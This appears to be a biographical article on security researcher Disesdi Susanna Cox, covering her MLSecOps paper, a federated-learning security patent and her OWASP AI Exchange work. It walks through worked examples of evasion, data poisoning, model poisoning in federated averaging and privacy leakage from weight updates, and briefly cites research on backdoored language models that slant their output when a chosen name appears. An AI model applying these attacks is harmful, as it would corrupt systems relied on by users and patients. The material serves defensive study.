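# The career of Disesdi Susanna Cox in AI security

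## Early career in political work, red teaming and data science, to 2021

Disesdi Susanna Cox is an American security architect and researcher who works on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack. Her profiles and writing from 2026 use the name Disesdi Shoshana Cox, including *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (2026), an issue of her newsletter. She is on the core author team of the OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security threats and controls, and in 2022 she wrote a paper on building security into the daily running of machine-learning systems. She started out in red teaming, attacking computer systems professionally, and later publicly criticized how AI companies use the term and its methods. Nearly everything known about her career before 2022 comes from short biographies that she wrote or supplied.

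### Red teams, threat models and attacks on machine learning

A red team attacks an organisation's systems with the owner's permission, to find weak points before a hostile attacker does. A blue team defends those systems. In a purple team the two work together, so the defenders can see each attack as it happens and adjust. In *AI Red Teaming Isn't Enough*, an interview on the podcast of the cloud-services firm GlobalDots, Cox describes penetration tests as narrow in scope, targeting one application or one network. A full red-team engagement may also cover the building and the people in it. The team might follow an employee through a locked door or talk someone into handing over a password, if the agreed rules of engagement allow it.

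In threat modelling, a team describes a system, usually with a diagram, and works out what could go wrong, without needing to attack it. In *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI*, a set of conference slides, Cox (2024) takes four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by practitioners. The team asks what it is building, how that could fail or be abused, how to respond, and whether the response was good enough. A team building an appointments website for a clinic, for example, would first sketch the browser, the web server and the patient database. It might then notice that a patient could change a number in the web address and read someone else's booking. In response, it would add a check, on every request, that the booking belongs to the person who is logged in. A tester would then change the number to see whether the check works. Cox calls threat modelling the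 original purple-team technique, because it gets defenders to think like attackers. She also repeats the manifesto's warning against the "Hero Threat Modeler", the idea that only people with a special gift can do it.

The clinic's flaw is an ordinary software flaw. A programmer left out a check, and another programmer can add it. Machine-learning systems have many such flaws too. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, describes the ShadowRay vulnerability, in which weak authentication let attackers seize computing resources and take data. But a learned model has further weaknesses, which *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021) traces to components that traditional systems do not have.

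An evasion attack exploits one of these weaknesses by altering the model's input. For example, a spam filter trained on past mail might score words: 3 points for "prize", 1 for "invoice" and minus 2 for "meeting". It blocks any message that scores 3 or more. A message containing "prize" and "invoice" scores 4 and is blocked. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score drops to 2 and the message gets through. The filter calculated the score correctly, so there is no bug to fix. If the owner changes the score for "meeting" to zero, a genuine email containing "meeting" and "prize" scores 3 and is blocked. Real models have far more than three weights, but an attacker can often calculate or estimate the gradient, which is how much the output changes with each small change to the input, and use it to find the most damaging changes. In the slides, Cox says without qualification that an attacker can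 trick any system that works with a gradient.

Data poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. The same spammer might open several hundred mail accounts, send "prize" messages to all of them and mark every one as legitimate. When the filter retrains on those labels, the weight for "prize" falls from 3 to 1. The original message now scores 2 and gets through unaltered, as does everyone else's prize spam. Standard protections may not help. Deloitte point out that encryption can keep the development servers private but will not secure a model that has already learned from poisoned data.

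### From policy to red teaming and data

By her own account, Cox's first job was in policy. Her speaker biography for the 2024 San Francisco conference of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, starts with her work as a teenage policy analyst. The episode page for The MLSecOps Podcast's *A Closer Look at "Securing AIML Systems in the Age of Information Warfare"* calls her a "former political operative". These could be one job or two, since an analyst studies policy while an operative works to win campaigns or votes, and neither biography gives a party, candidate, office or year. Her interest in policy seems to have lasted. When GlobalDots asked what she would do outside technology, policy was her first answer.

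Cox told GlobalDots that she was "a red teamer initially" and then, in about 2010, began to look into how AI systems could break. She remembers a large literature on attacking such systems mathematically, and being disturbed by what she saw. Her memory of the literature is plausible, since researchers were publishing on how spammers evade learned filters by the mid-2000s, well before attacks on image classifiers made the subject widely known in the 2010s.

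The 2010 date is harder to check, because it rests on Cox's recollection and she has no paper from those years to confirm it. According to SANS, a security training organisation, her first AI security paper was also her first on machine-learning security operations. That paper, *Securing AIML Systems in the Age of Information Warfare*, was published in April 2022, roughly twelve years after the date she gives. Such a gap is not strange in security work, because employers rarely want their weaknesses in print.

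The 2024 slides give the fullest sequence of her jobs after red teaming: data scientist, machine-learning engineer, AI architect and then chief data officer, which belongs to her later career. The titles suggest that she moved from analysing data and building models to keeping models running, and then to designing whole systems. The OWASP biography describes her field as engineering "mission-critical AI for aerospace and defense", with a research focus on safety-critical systems, those whose failure can injure or kill. It names no company, aircraft or programme. None of the biographies names an employer for any job before 2022 or gives the dates when she moved from one job to the next.

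Two more biographies mostly give the length of Cox's experience. Infosecurity Magazine and the page for *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, a Shostack + Associates training course she taught in 2026, both credit her with more than a decade in mission-critical AI.

| Profile | Date | Early work it names | Time span it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MLSecOps Podcast | 2023 to 2025 | Political operative | None |
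| OWASP | 2024 | Teenage policy analyst, red team lead, data scientist | None |
| Cox, slides | 2024 | Red teamer, data scientist, machine-learning engineer, AI architect | None |
| Shostack + Associates | 2026 | Mathematician, red team lead, data scientist | Over a decade in mission-critical AI |
| GlobalDots | Undated | Red teamer, later red team lead | AI security since about 2010 |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Undated | None | More than a decade in mission-critical AI |
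| SANS | Undated | "Ex-hacker" | None |

The podcast episode is dated 2023 to 2025 because its page shows no date and The MLSecOps Podcast was active in those years. If the episode is from 2023, it would be the earliest of these profiles. It is also the only one that uses the word "operative".

The biographies in the table don't contradict each other, but each is short and leaves things out. Red teaming followed by data science is the most consistent part, though this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Cox is probably the source every time. The policy work appears in 2024 and is gone by 2026, when "mathematician" first appears, without a related post or qualification. The phrase "more than a decade" fits a start in 2010, but in 2026 it would also fit a start in 2015. It also refers to mission-critical AI generally, whereas the 2010 date is for AI security.

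### Training

Cox's GitHub profile lists eighteen certificates. Ten are from IBM, five are from the security training company Infosec, and one each is from Palo Alto Networks, the University of Colorado and the Technical University of Munich. Four are "specializations", which are normally awarded for finishing a series of courses, so the list may count some courses twice.

Most of the subjects suit someone who works in both attack and defence. The IBM courses include penetration testing, incident response, threat intelligence and network security, along with two on data science and machine learning. The Infosec courses teach Python for successive stages of an intrusion: gaining access, keeping it, stealing credentials, moving to other machines and taking data out. One covers active defence. The two university certificates both concern aviation. Colorado's is in cybersecurity policy for aviation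 and internet infrastructure, and Munich's is in digitalisation in aeronautics. They fit the aerospace work in the OWASP biography, though they are not evidence that she did it.

The list has no dates, so it does not show what Cox had studied by 2021. Each entry has a code of the kind course providers issue for verification, so the certificates are easier to check than any of the jobs. All of them, including the two from universities, are for courses, and none of the biographies mentions a degree.

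### Early code projects

The same GitHub profile describes four small projects apart from the 2022 paper. Each description is a line or two long and gives no dates or results, and only one contains a clue to the project's age.

The project closest to aerospace explores machine-learning attacks on physical unclonable functions, which are circuits that work as hardware fingerprints. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips, so when the circuit receives a string of bits, called a challenge, it returns a response specific to that chip. The owner records some challenge-response pairs before a device ships, and can later verify the device by sending a recorded challenge and comparing the responses. The device does not need to store a secret key, which is attractive for the two uses Cox names, unmanned aircraft and small connected devices.

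But the responses may be predictable. In a well-known design, the arbiter circuit, a signal races along two paths through a row of switches set by the challenge. With 64 switches there are 2^64 possible challenges, far too many for an attacker to record. But which path wins depends, to a good approximation, on a weighted sum with only 65 unknown delay terms. An attacker who collects enough pairs can train a model to estimate those terms, predict the response to a new challenge and impersonate the device. The danger extends beyond drones. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Cybersecurity Maps Aviation Threat Landscape* reports that other researchers achieved 98% success in modelling a function proposed for an aviation radio system, which could let an attacker pose as a legitimate aircraft.

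A second project looks for cultural bias in small collections of text. It uses Word2Vec, a neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers, a vector, so that words from similar contexts get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the agreement: 1 for the same direction, 0 for no relation. Cox was extending the Word Embedding Association Test, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues proposed in 2016, so the project cannot be older than that. The test computes for each word w

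s(w) = average cosine with set A − average cosine with set B

and then compares two groups of words. Let A hold pleasant words and B unpleasant ones. If flower names average 0.6 with A and 0.2 with B, they score 0.4. Insect names at 0.3 and 0.5 score −0.2. The gap of 0.6 means that the text associates flowers with pleasantness more than it does insects. Replace flowers and insects with names common in two communities, and the same arithmetic measures a prejudice. Caliskan's group worked with vectors trained on an enormous crawl of the web. A small corpus is harder, since a word that occurs only a few times gets an unreliable vector, and Cox presents the work as a proof of concept.

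The password project sorts passwords into several classes by entropy, a measure of how hard they are to guess. Simple strength meters count characters and symbols, so they overrate passwords such as "P@ssw0rd1!". Ten characters drawn at random from the 94 on a keyboard would have about 66 bits of entropy, but these weren't drawn at random, and a password cracker will try them early. Cox's version uses TF-IDF, which gives most weight to fragments that are frequent in one item and rare in the collection. It feeds the result to extreme gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A classifier of this kind can learn from examples that a familiar pattern is weak, even with symbols added.

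The last project, a program by Cox, automatically generates and charts Axelrod tournaments among many strategies. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round to cooperate or defect. In the usual scoring, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won Axelrod's tournament. Over five rounds it loses to a constant defector by 4 points to 9, but two tit-for-tat players make 15 each and two constant defectors only 5 each, so the result of a tournament depends heavily on which strategies enter. Cox used game theory again in the 2022 paper to model information warfare between the attackers and defenders of a machine-learning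 system.

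## The 2022 paper on defending machine-learning systems, and the talks built on it

Cox has cited her April 2022 paper, *Securing AIML Systems in the Age of Information Warfare*, in talks and profiles since it appeared. "AIML" is her shorthand for AI and machine learning. Information warfare means using or manipulating information to gain an advantage over an opponent, and a system that learns from data gives attackers something new to manipulate. According to its abstract, the paper presents an architecture for securing such systems, a game-theoretic model of the contest between attacker and defender, and a threat-modelling method that treats an attack as a path of conditions.

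The paper is on Zenodo, a repository where researchers upload their own work without peer review, and its record lists no journal or conference. Zenodo lets uploaders enter the publication date, so the April 2022 date comes from Cox. Her slides for the 2024 San Francisco conference link to a copy on her website, and by November of that year she was linking to Zenodo instead. The bibliography supports the April 2022 date. The latest dates in it are 21 and 23 March 2022, for a White House fact sheet and a *New York Times* article about possible cyberattacks, and a paper finished a year or two later would probably have cited something newer.

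### MLOps and MLSecOps

Cox fitted her architecture to MLOps, the practices that teams use to build, deploy and monitor machine-learning systems continuously. MLOps grew out of DevOps, which *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces to Patrick Debois in 2008. Developers wanted frequent updates and the people running the software wanted stability, so DevOps made them share one largely automated process. Machine learning adds a difficulty, because a model can get worse while its code stays the same. In the first months of Covid-19, many models lost accuracy when incoming data stopped resembling the training data, according to *Are you ready for MLSecOps?* (2020), a blog post by the IT services company NTT DATA. MLOps teams therefore keep monitoring the data and retraining the model.

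In her San Francisco slides, Cox defines MLSecOps as the integration of AI-specific protections into the MLOps pipeline. Her argument starts with monitoring. The quality of incoming data can fall because the population or the thing the model predicts has changed, or because someone is tampering with the data. These causes may look the same on a chart of the model's accuracy. A team that expects only ordinary decay might retrain the model on the newest data, which is what someone poisoning that data wants.

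Cox also states in the slides that production-grade machine learning at scale is impossible without MLSecOps. Taken literally, this is too strong, since companies ran large machine-learning systems for years before the term existed. The claim is easier to defend if it means running them safely.

The architecture has parts for auditing, for detecting threats to data and for detecting information warfare. Cox has also called it platform-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't depend on one vendor's tools, and "debiasing". The second term is unexpected in a security paper, but her references help to explain it. Those on auditing come largely from AI ethics and include proposals for documenting data sets and for companies to audit their own algorithms before release. Those on information warfare are mostly about social media, including Russian troll accounts on Twitter, automated accounts, and recommendation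 algorithms that amplify political content. Either prejudice or an attacker can skew a data set, and a record of where each item came from helps to establish the cause.

### Four conditions for an attack

Cox's attack model uses the military names Red for the attacker and Blue for the defender. Red must have access to the system, know enough about it, and have the resources and skill to carry out the attack. The result must also harm Blue's mission. "Boolean path" means that a logical "and" joins these conditions:

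attack succeeds = access AND knowledge AND capability AND impact

If any one of them is false, the attack fails.

The four conditions come from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. *Measuring Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency* (Snyder, Mayer and colleagues, 2020) sets them out for US Air Force weapon systems, and Cox's wording in a 2024 talk follows it almost exactly. She lists the RAND study in her paper's bibliography, but in the talk she gives her own paper as the source. Her contribution is to apply the conditions to machine learning. Red can gain knowledge by sending a model queries and studying the answers. It can reach the training data through user-submitted content, a feedback loop, a supplier or an ordinary break-in.

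Using a system's normal inputs requires no intrusion. In December 2018, the blogging site Tumblr changed its policy on adult posts and used machine learning to flag them. Some users got past the filter by adding innocuous, unrelated content to their posts, according to *Odyssey*, a technical report from the US research organisation MITRE (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021).

To see how the model works, suppose a video site retrains its recommender every night on viewers' likes, and a propaganda group wants the site to recommend its channel. For each condition, the table gives one way the group could meet it and one control that would stop the group.

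| Condition | What the group does | Control that breaks the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Opens 2,000 accounts and likes its own videos | The site trains only on likes from accounts at least 60 days old |
| Knowledge | Uses test accounts to learn how many likes move a video up | The site changes the weight of a like every week, so the findings go stale |
| Capability | Runs software that makes the accounts behave like real viewers | The site demands a separate phone number for each account, which makes 2,000 too expensive |
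| Impact | Gets its videos in front of ordinary viewers | The site compares each new model with the last and keeps the old one if a few channels jump |

None of these controls is perfect. The group can let its accounts age for 60 days or buy old ones, but doing so adds to its costs. Snyder and colleagues treat the first three conditions as Red's costs and the fourth as its benefit. In their example, Red can stop aerial refuelling by disabling equipment on the tanker aircraft or disrupting fuel operations at the base. If both have the same effect but attacking the base costs Red less, Blue should worry more about the base. They regard this reasoning as less pessimistic than the common view that an attacker needs only one opening while a defender must close them all.

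The structure also gives a rule for scoring defences. Snyder and colleagues use a scale from 5, where Blue has little idea how an attack might come, to 1, where Blue has tested a countermeasure and found it adequate. Blue gets its best (lowest) score when Red needs several things together, and its worst (highest) when Red can choose between routes. Suppose the video site scores 2 for protecting its training data against false likes, but 5 for a data supplier nobody has checked. Access then scores 5, because Red can use either route. If knowledge scores 4, capability 3 and impact 1, the whole path scores 1, because Red needs all four.

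That top score may be unreliable because it rests entirely on the comparison between old and new models, and a patient group could move its channel up so slowly that no single night's change looks odd. The conditions also overlap in practice, since one stolen administrator's password might provide access, reveal how the ranking works and let the group switch off the comparison. Snyder and colleagues warn that a simple dashboard of numbers can't do this job, and they want the working teams to document each countermeasure as well as score it.

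### Speed and the OODA loop

The second part of Cox's model, the OODA loop, deals with time. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle that the US Air Force officer John Boyd used to describe combat. The side that completes the cycle faster gains the initiative and keeps the other side confused. Snyder and colleagues connect this to the knowledge condition, because what Red has learned about a system is useful only until Blue changes it. A defender who changes the system before Red can exploit that knowledge is "inside" Red's loop.

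Cox argues that machine learning favours the attacker in this contest in two ways. AI can help Red gather and filter information, decide and act more quickly. Red's access to Blue's data and feedback loops shortens Red's decision loop further, so Blue may struggle to act faster than Red.

On the video site, the propaganda group observes which videos the site recommends, works out which likes affected the recommendations, decides what to try next and acts through its accounts. The site retrains every night, so the group sees the results each morning. If staff review the rankings once a week, the group can make seven attempts before anyone responds. With stolen access to the site's internal measurements, it might not need to wait until morning. The site could slow the group down by holding each like for a random three to ten days before training on it. This would also make it harder for the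 group to tell which action caused which result, but the site's recommendations would be slower to reflect what real viewers enjoy.

The claim is most convincing for systems like this one, which keep learning from their users. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) had already listed the manipulation of such systems among its top ten risks, describing it as subtle and fairly easy to carry out. If a model's owner has stopped training it, Red can still learn from its answers but can't use them to reshape it. Cox also argues from structure. Her abstract lists an architecture, models and metrics, but no experiment to measure how much faster an attacker becomes.

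Red may not need to manipulate what people see on a platform if it can gain access to the model that writes the text. One of Cox's references, by Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov, describes language models that an attacker has altered to slant their output when a chosen name appears. In terms of the four conditions, the access comes through the model's supply chain and the impact falls on the readers.

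### The 2024 talks

In 2024 Cox turned this into advice for working teams. Her San Francisco slides describe data as "the new oil" in 2012 and "the new attack vector" in 2024. To map where a system is open to attack, she asks teams to know their data's flows (the routes it takes through the system), provenance (where it came from) and governance (who may use, change or approve it). For the video site, the data flows from a viewer's like through storage and filtering to the nightly training, and mapping that route would reveal the unchecked supplier. Cox adds that teams easily forget their own data scientists as a source, though their experiments use and generate data that may be stored without protection.

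She then asks whether the system is secure, whether the team can operationalise it and whether it scales. The first question is partly meant to get developers and data scientists thinking about security, including whether they know all the software their system depends on. Operationalising a control means making it a routine part of running the system. An analyst who inspects suspicious accounts by hand might catch every fake in a trial, but the control fails on scale if the analyst can check 200 accounts a day and the site gains 50,000. Cox tells teams with no plan for monitoring their systems, outputs and data that they very likely already have security problems.

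In a later talk that year, Cox compared her attack model with two other ways of listing threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by what they damage, such as a model's availability or the privacy of its training data, while the OWASP AI Exchange sorts them by stage of the system's life. Cox's model starts with what the attacker needs. This makes it better for judging whether one control can make up for another's weakness, but it doesn't catalogue attacks, so a team would still want one of the others. She ended the talk by advising teams to prepare not only to prevent attacks but also to limit the damage and return to a trusted state. For the video site, that means keeping last week's model and the data used to train it.

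A team can't use the three questions to decide how much protection a given system needs. Cox addresses this in another paper, *AI-DAL*, whose abstract she reproduces in her *MLSecOps Reference Repository* (2023), a public reading list on GitHub. She borrows from aerospace, where engineers set stricter design requirements for software whose failure would do more harm. A team would assign each AI project or component a design assurance level based on the harm it could cause. For example, a system that steers an aircraft would get a much higher level than a film recommender. The team would then document that it had met the requirements.

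### The claim to be first

Cox told GlobalDots that her 2022 paper was the first on machine-learning security operations and contained the first architecture for putting such defences in place. She was not the first to use the term "MLSecOps", which appears in the title of an NTT DATA post from May 2020. The security researcher Eugene Neelou says in the slides for a 2022 talk, *Introducing MLSecOps*, that he coined it in 2017. A colleague repeats this in Robust Intelligence's *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023), but neither produces a document from 2017.

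Others had written about the problem before Cox. In January 2020, McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning identified 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system, which they divided into nine components from raw data to outputs. They already considered data the most important aspect of securing such a system. They acknowledged earlier work, but wrote that it had tended to treat the subject as "operations security", protecting systems already in use. In April 2021, Winder and colleagues mapped attacks, consequences and countermeasures across the life of a model.

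Her claim about the architecture is harder to judge. NTT DATA's post includes a "suggested MLSecOps Framework" with controls for each stage: adversarial examples in the training data, penetration tests during training, and checks on inputs once the model is in use. It is only a few paragraphs long and could count as either a rough architecture or a checklist. McGraw and colleagues chose to focus on engineering and design over operations. Cox therefore has a reasonable claim to the first full paper to present an architecture under the name MLSecOps, which is a narrower claim than the one she made to GlobalDots.

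Others were working on the same idea that year. According to LF AI & Data's *Attending Meetings*, a Linux Foundation working group on MLSecOps, with members from IBM, Microsoft and General Motors, had scheduled a meeting for September 2022. Zhang's first paper on "SecMLOps" followed at a software-quality conference in December, according to Carleton University's *New publication conceptualizing the secure machine learning operations (SecMLOps) paradigm*. Both dates are later than Cox's. Claims to be first are common in this field, but an adjective usually narrows them. Zhang and colleagues call their 2026 version the first "systematic" paradigm for security throughout MLOps, and *Towards Secure MLOps* presents a first "comprehensive" mapping. Zhang and colleagues went further than a design by testing theirs on a pedestrian-detection system under several kinds of attack and measuring how much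 the protections reduced performance.

The clearest sign of interest in Cox's paper is an episode about it on The MLSecOps Podcast. Protect AI, which sells security tools for machine learning, presents the podcast. Cox's reading list, which opens with the paper's abstract, had 21 stars and 5 forks (copies made by other users) on GitHub by April 2025, and two community lists of AI security resources include it. This attention is modest, and some of it is for the reading list more than the paper. The term "MLSecOps" has spread further. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a practical guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, uses it for a whole discipline. But NTT DATA and Neelou also use the term, so its spread is weak evidence of Cox's influence.

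## The federated-learning patent, the OWASP AI Exchange and European standards, from 2023

By 2024 Cox was applying her ideas about secure pipelines to a phone app that monitors pregnancies, made by BobiHealth, a start-up in San Antonio, Texas. Its founder, Dave Esra, incorporated the company in May 2023 and launched the app on Apple's store a year later, according to the San Antonio Report, a local news site. The app had nearly 500 downloads in its first weeks. Users enter symptoms by hand or connect a device such as an Apple Watch, and the app estimates their risk of complications, including pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), infection and haemorrhage.

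Cox's GitHub profile lists her as chief data officer, but the San Antonio Report says that she "served as BobiHealth's data pipeline architect". In a company this small, both titles could describe the same work. The story quotes both Cox and Esra, so this job is better documented than her earlier ones, which only her own biographies mention.

### Federated learning and its weaknesses

A company usually trains a model by collecting users' data on its own servers. Federated learning leaves the data on users' devices and sends the model to them instead. Cox told the San Antonio Report that BobiHealth sends "mini-models" to users' phones, which train them on each user's data and send back only the models. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange guide, divides the process into four steps: the server sends out a model, each device updates its copy, the devices return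 their copies, and the server combines them.

The usual way to combine them is federated averaging, a weighted average in which a device with more data counts for more:

new model = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here w₁ is the model from the first device and n₁ is the number of records used to train it. Suppose the model is one number, a normal systolic blood pressure, and the app raises an alert when a reading is 20 above it. One phone with 30 readings returns 118 and another with 10 readings returns 126. The new model is (30 × 118 + 10 × 126) / 40 = 120, so the app alerts at 140.

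The server never receives the readings, so it can't check them. If ten phones count equally and nine return 120, an attacker who controls the tenth can raise the average to 140 by returning 320. Every user's app then stays silent until her blood pressure reaches 160. A value of 320 is easy to spot when the model is a single number, but real models have thousands or millions of numbers, few of which have an obvious normal range.

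Federated learning also protects privacy less than it seems to. Suppose each phone moves the model a tenth of the way towards the user's latest reading. If the server sends out 120 and gets 124 back, the reading must have been 120 + 4 / 0.1 = 160. OWASP warn that a dishonest central party can recover user data in much this way, by comparing the weights it sent with those it received. They conclude that federated learning lowers the risk of all the data leaking but raises the risk of some of it leaking. Cox told the San Antonio Report that a user's data never leaves the device. Even if that is true, the company might still be able to work out what the data was.

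BobiHealth's answer to this is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result reveals little about any one person. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, including someone's records can make any result at most about 11% more likely, too little for an observer to tell whether that person took part. The noise also stops a model from memorising details that an attacker could later extract. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting trained models in privacy-preserving federated learning* (2024), a UK government blog post, gives the example of researchers who extracted social security numbers from trained language models. In the blood-pressure example, noise might change the reading of 160 to 151 before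 training, so the server would recover 151. The errors largely cancel out over thousands of phones, but the model learns less from each phone.

### The patent

Bobi, Inc., the company behind BobiHealth, applied for a patent on its security method on 27 February 2024 and received US 12,093,400 B1, "Systems and methods for model security in distributed model training applications", on 17 September. *Patent Drafting Analysis of BOBI, INC.'s Model Security in Distributed AI Training*, by the patent-search software company PatSnap, names the inventors as David Esra of San Antonio and Susanna Cox of Chattanooga, Tennessee. The San Antonio Report also places her in Chattanooga. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists the same two inventors and no other patent under Cox's name. Bobi, Inc. owns the patent, although Cox's SANS profile says that she "holds a patent in AI security".

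A patent's claims define what it covers, and another company infringes a claim only by doing everything in it. The first claim here describes a method, and the other two independent claims repeat it almost word for word for a computer system and for stored software. Going by PatSnap's breakdown, the method runs as follows:

1. The server sends its central model to a user's phone, creating a first local model.
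2. The phone collects physiological and health data in near real time and assembles a first data set.
3. A local data review compares the data with thresholds, looking for anomalies, and the phone filters these out.
4. The phone applies differential privacy to produce a second data set.
5. The phone trains a second local model.
6. The phone runs a security review of that model.
7. The server runs its own security review of the model.
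8. The server combines the model with one from another user's phone.
9. The server audits how well the central model performs, updates it and sends the new version to many devices.

The order of the checks matters because a blood pressure of 400, which indicates a faulty sensor or an attack, is easier to spot before the phone adds noise. The checks also back each other up. An attacker who owns the phone may be able to alter the app and skip steps 3 and 6, but not step 7, which happens on the server. If the server in the earlier example refuses any model outside the range 100 to 140, the attacker can return at most 140, which moves the average to 122 instead of 140. An attacker who controls five of the ten phones could still move it to 130. The checks limit the damage from poisoning but don't eliminate it, and false readings that look normal would pass all of them.

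The hardest part is choosing the thresholds. PatSnap regard it as a legal weakness that the first claim requires a "generated edge threshold" without covering how to generate one. The choice is also a medical problem, because doctors treat a systolic pressure of 160 or more in pregnancy as severe. A filter that discards everything above 160 would block a crude attack, but it would also discard readings from the women whose data matters most for training the app's model. The noise that protects a user's privacy could also affect whether she gets an alert, because in one of the narrower claims the model makes its prediction about the pregnancy from the second data set.

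Another narrow claim allows the central model to receive altered data if the user gives permission, and one drawing shows the server reviewing a data set with added noise. The patent therefore covers a version in which some data leaves the phone, though the app doesn't necessarily work that way.

Much of the rest looks like MLSecOps as Cox had described it, with a control at each stage. In the drawings, a failed review leads to a security-incident process, and a new model must pass tests and an approval step before release. Some claims add failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and the effects of each failure. Aerospace engineers have used this method for decades, and Cox's paper on design assurance levels also draws on aerospace. Esra had already applied for a patent on the app itself, so the security design was probably more Cox's work than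 his, although patents do not record which inventor contributed what.

Cox told the San Antonio Report that others already used federated learning and differential privacy, and that BobiHealth had added "a security back-end" for any device or sensor that gathers data. In August 2024 Bobi filed a second application under the same title, describing a similar process from the server's side. A US patent examiner rejected all 20 of its claims as obvious in March 2026, according to IP Author's *Systems and Methods for Model Security in Distributed Model Training Applications*, a page that tracks the case. The examiner found federated training with anomaly detection in one earlier document, differential privacy in another and the server's security review in a third. The rejection was "non-final", so Bobi could still contest the rejection or amend the claims, and it does not cancel the patent already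 granted. But it suggests that the invention lies in the combination of these parts, since each existed before.

Patent examiners assess whether an invention is new and not obvious, but they don't test how many attacks it stops. Cox called the technology "defense-grade", a phrase with no fixed technical meaning, and Esra said the company planned to pitch it to the US Defense Department. When BobiHealth announced the patent in November 2024, it described the technology as a way to detect malicious content and keep it out of the central model, but gave no test results. The company's 2025 competition entry, MIT Solve's *BobiHealth* (2025), still presents federated learning with differential privacy as the app's way of protecting health data.

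### The OWASP AI Exchange

Cox's other main project in these years was the OWASP AI Exchange, a public guide. Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at the Dutch firm Software Improvement Group, founded it in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide". It took its present name a year later, and OWASP made it a flagship project in March 2025, according to OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*. Van der Veer is still lead editor. Aruneesh Salhotra leads promotion, collaboration and fundraising, and Behnaz Karimi leads red teaming and training.

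The guide covers all kinds of AI, from chatbots to systems built on hand-written rules, and sorts threats into three groups by where the attacker gets in. The table applies these groups to a pregnancy app.

| Group in the guide | Where the attack happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input threats | In normal use, through what someone sends to the model | Someone alters readings slightly so that the model misses a warning sign |
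| Development-time threats | In the training data, the engineers' systems or the supply chain | A hostile phone returns a poisoned model |
| Runtime conventional security threats | In the ordinary software and servers of the live system | An intruder breaks into a server and copies users' entries |

These groups can overlap. BobiHealth's phones collect training data while people are using the app, so an attack on development can happen in the live product. The guide deals with this by calling for the same protection wherever training data is held. It lists controls for each threat, including federated learning, although according to the guide federated learning also gives attackers more places to poison a model.

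Anyone can propose a change through GitHub, where the editors keep the text, or join the discussion on OWASP's Slack channels. Prospective authors must apply and pass a screening. Contributors must disclose any tie to a product they cite and, if AI gave them material help, say what they used it for. The guide is free of copyright restrictions, so a company or a standards committee can copy from it without asking or giving credit.

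The guide now runs to 383 pages, according to the project's home page, OWASP's *AI Exchange*. The overview puts the number of authors at more than 170, while the "hall of fame" on OWASP's contributors' page credits 83 people from 25 countries. Some members of the authors' group may not have a credited contribution yet.

### Cox's part in the guide

The hall of fame credits Cox with "Federated learning, testing, and much more" and gives her affiliation only as "OTW". No other entry mentions federated learning, but at least five others have credits for the testing section. The 83 people listed include Niklas Bunzel, who specializes in evasion attacks and co-wrote a 2025 paper with Cox.

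The passage on federated learning covers much of the same ground as the patent. It describes phones and sensors as the devices that do the training, warns that some of them may be malicious, and recommends adding noise to hide users' data from the server. It adds that leaving data where it is can help an international company that cannot legally move it across borders, and that sending less data saves bandwidth, but that devices differ in battery life, computing power and security, and an attacker might intercept a model on its way to or from them.

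These passages are unsigned and many people edit the guide, so the credit links Cox to the subject but not to particular sentences. The guide is more cautious on one point than she was in the San Antonio Report, stating that federated learning "does not sufficiently protect the client's data against the central party".

SANS describes her as a member of the "core author team" and as "AI Policy Lead", and Infosecurity Magazine also put her on the core author team. The contributors' page confirms that she did substantial work on the guide, but it has no "core author" category and lists no policy lead. It does list leadership roles for other people. For example, Chris Cochran led the work on AI agents in 2026, and Chris Ancharski was on the leadership team for part of 2024. Contributors can edit their own entries, and hers may be out of date. The overview also mentions a group that tracks laws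 and regulations, without naming its members, and a policy lead could well belong to it.

### From the guide to European and international standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to be secure but gives little technical detail. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply that detail. A company that follows one of these standards gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume its system meets the matching part of the law unless they find otherwise.

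The planned cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282. To support Article 15, it has to cover measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components such as pre-trained models, inputs designed to make a model fail, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. The AI Exchange had been collecting threats and controls for all of these, so its text was an obvious starting point.

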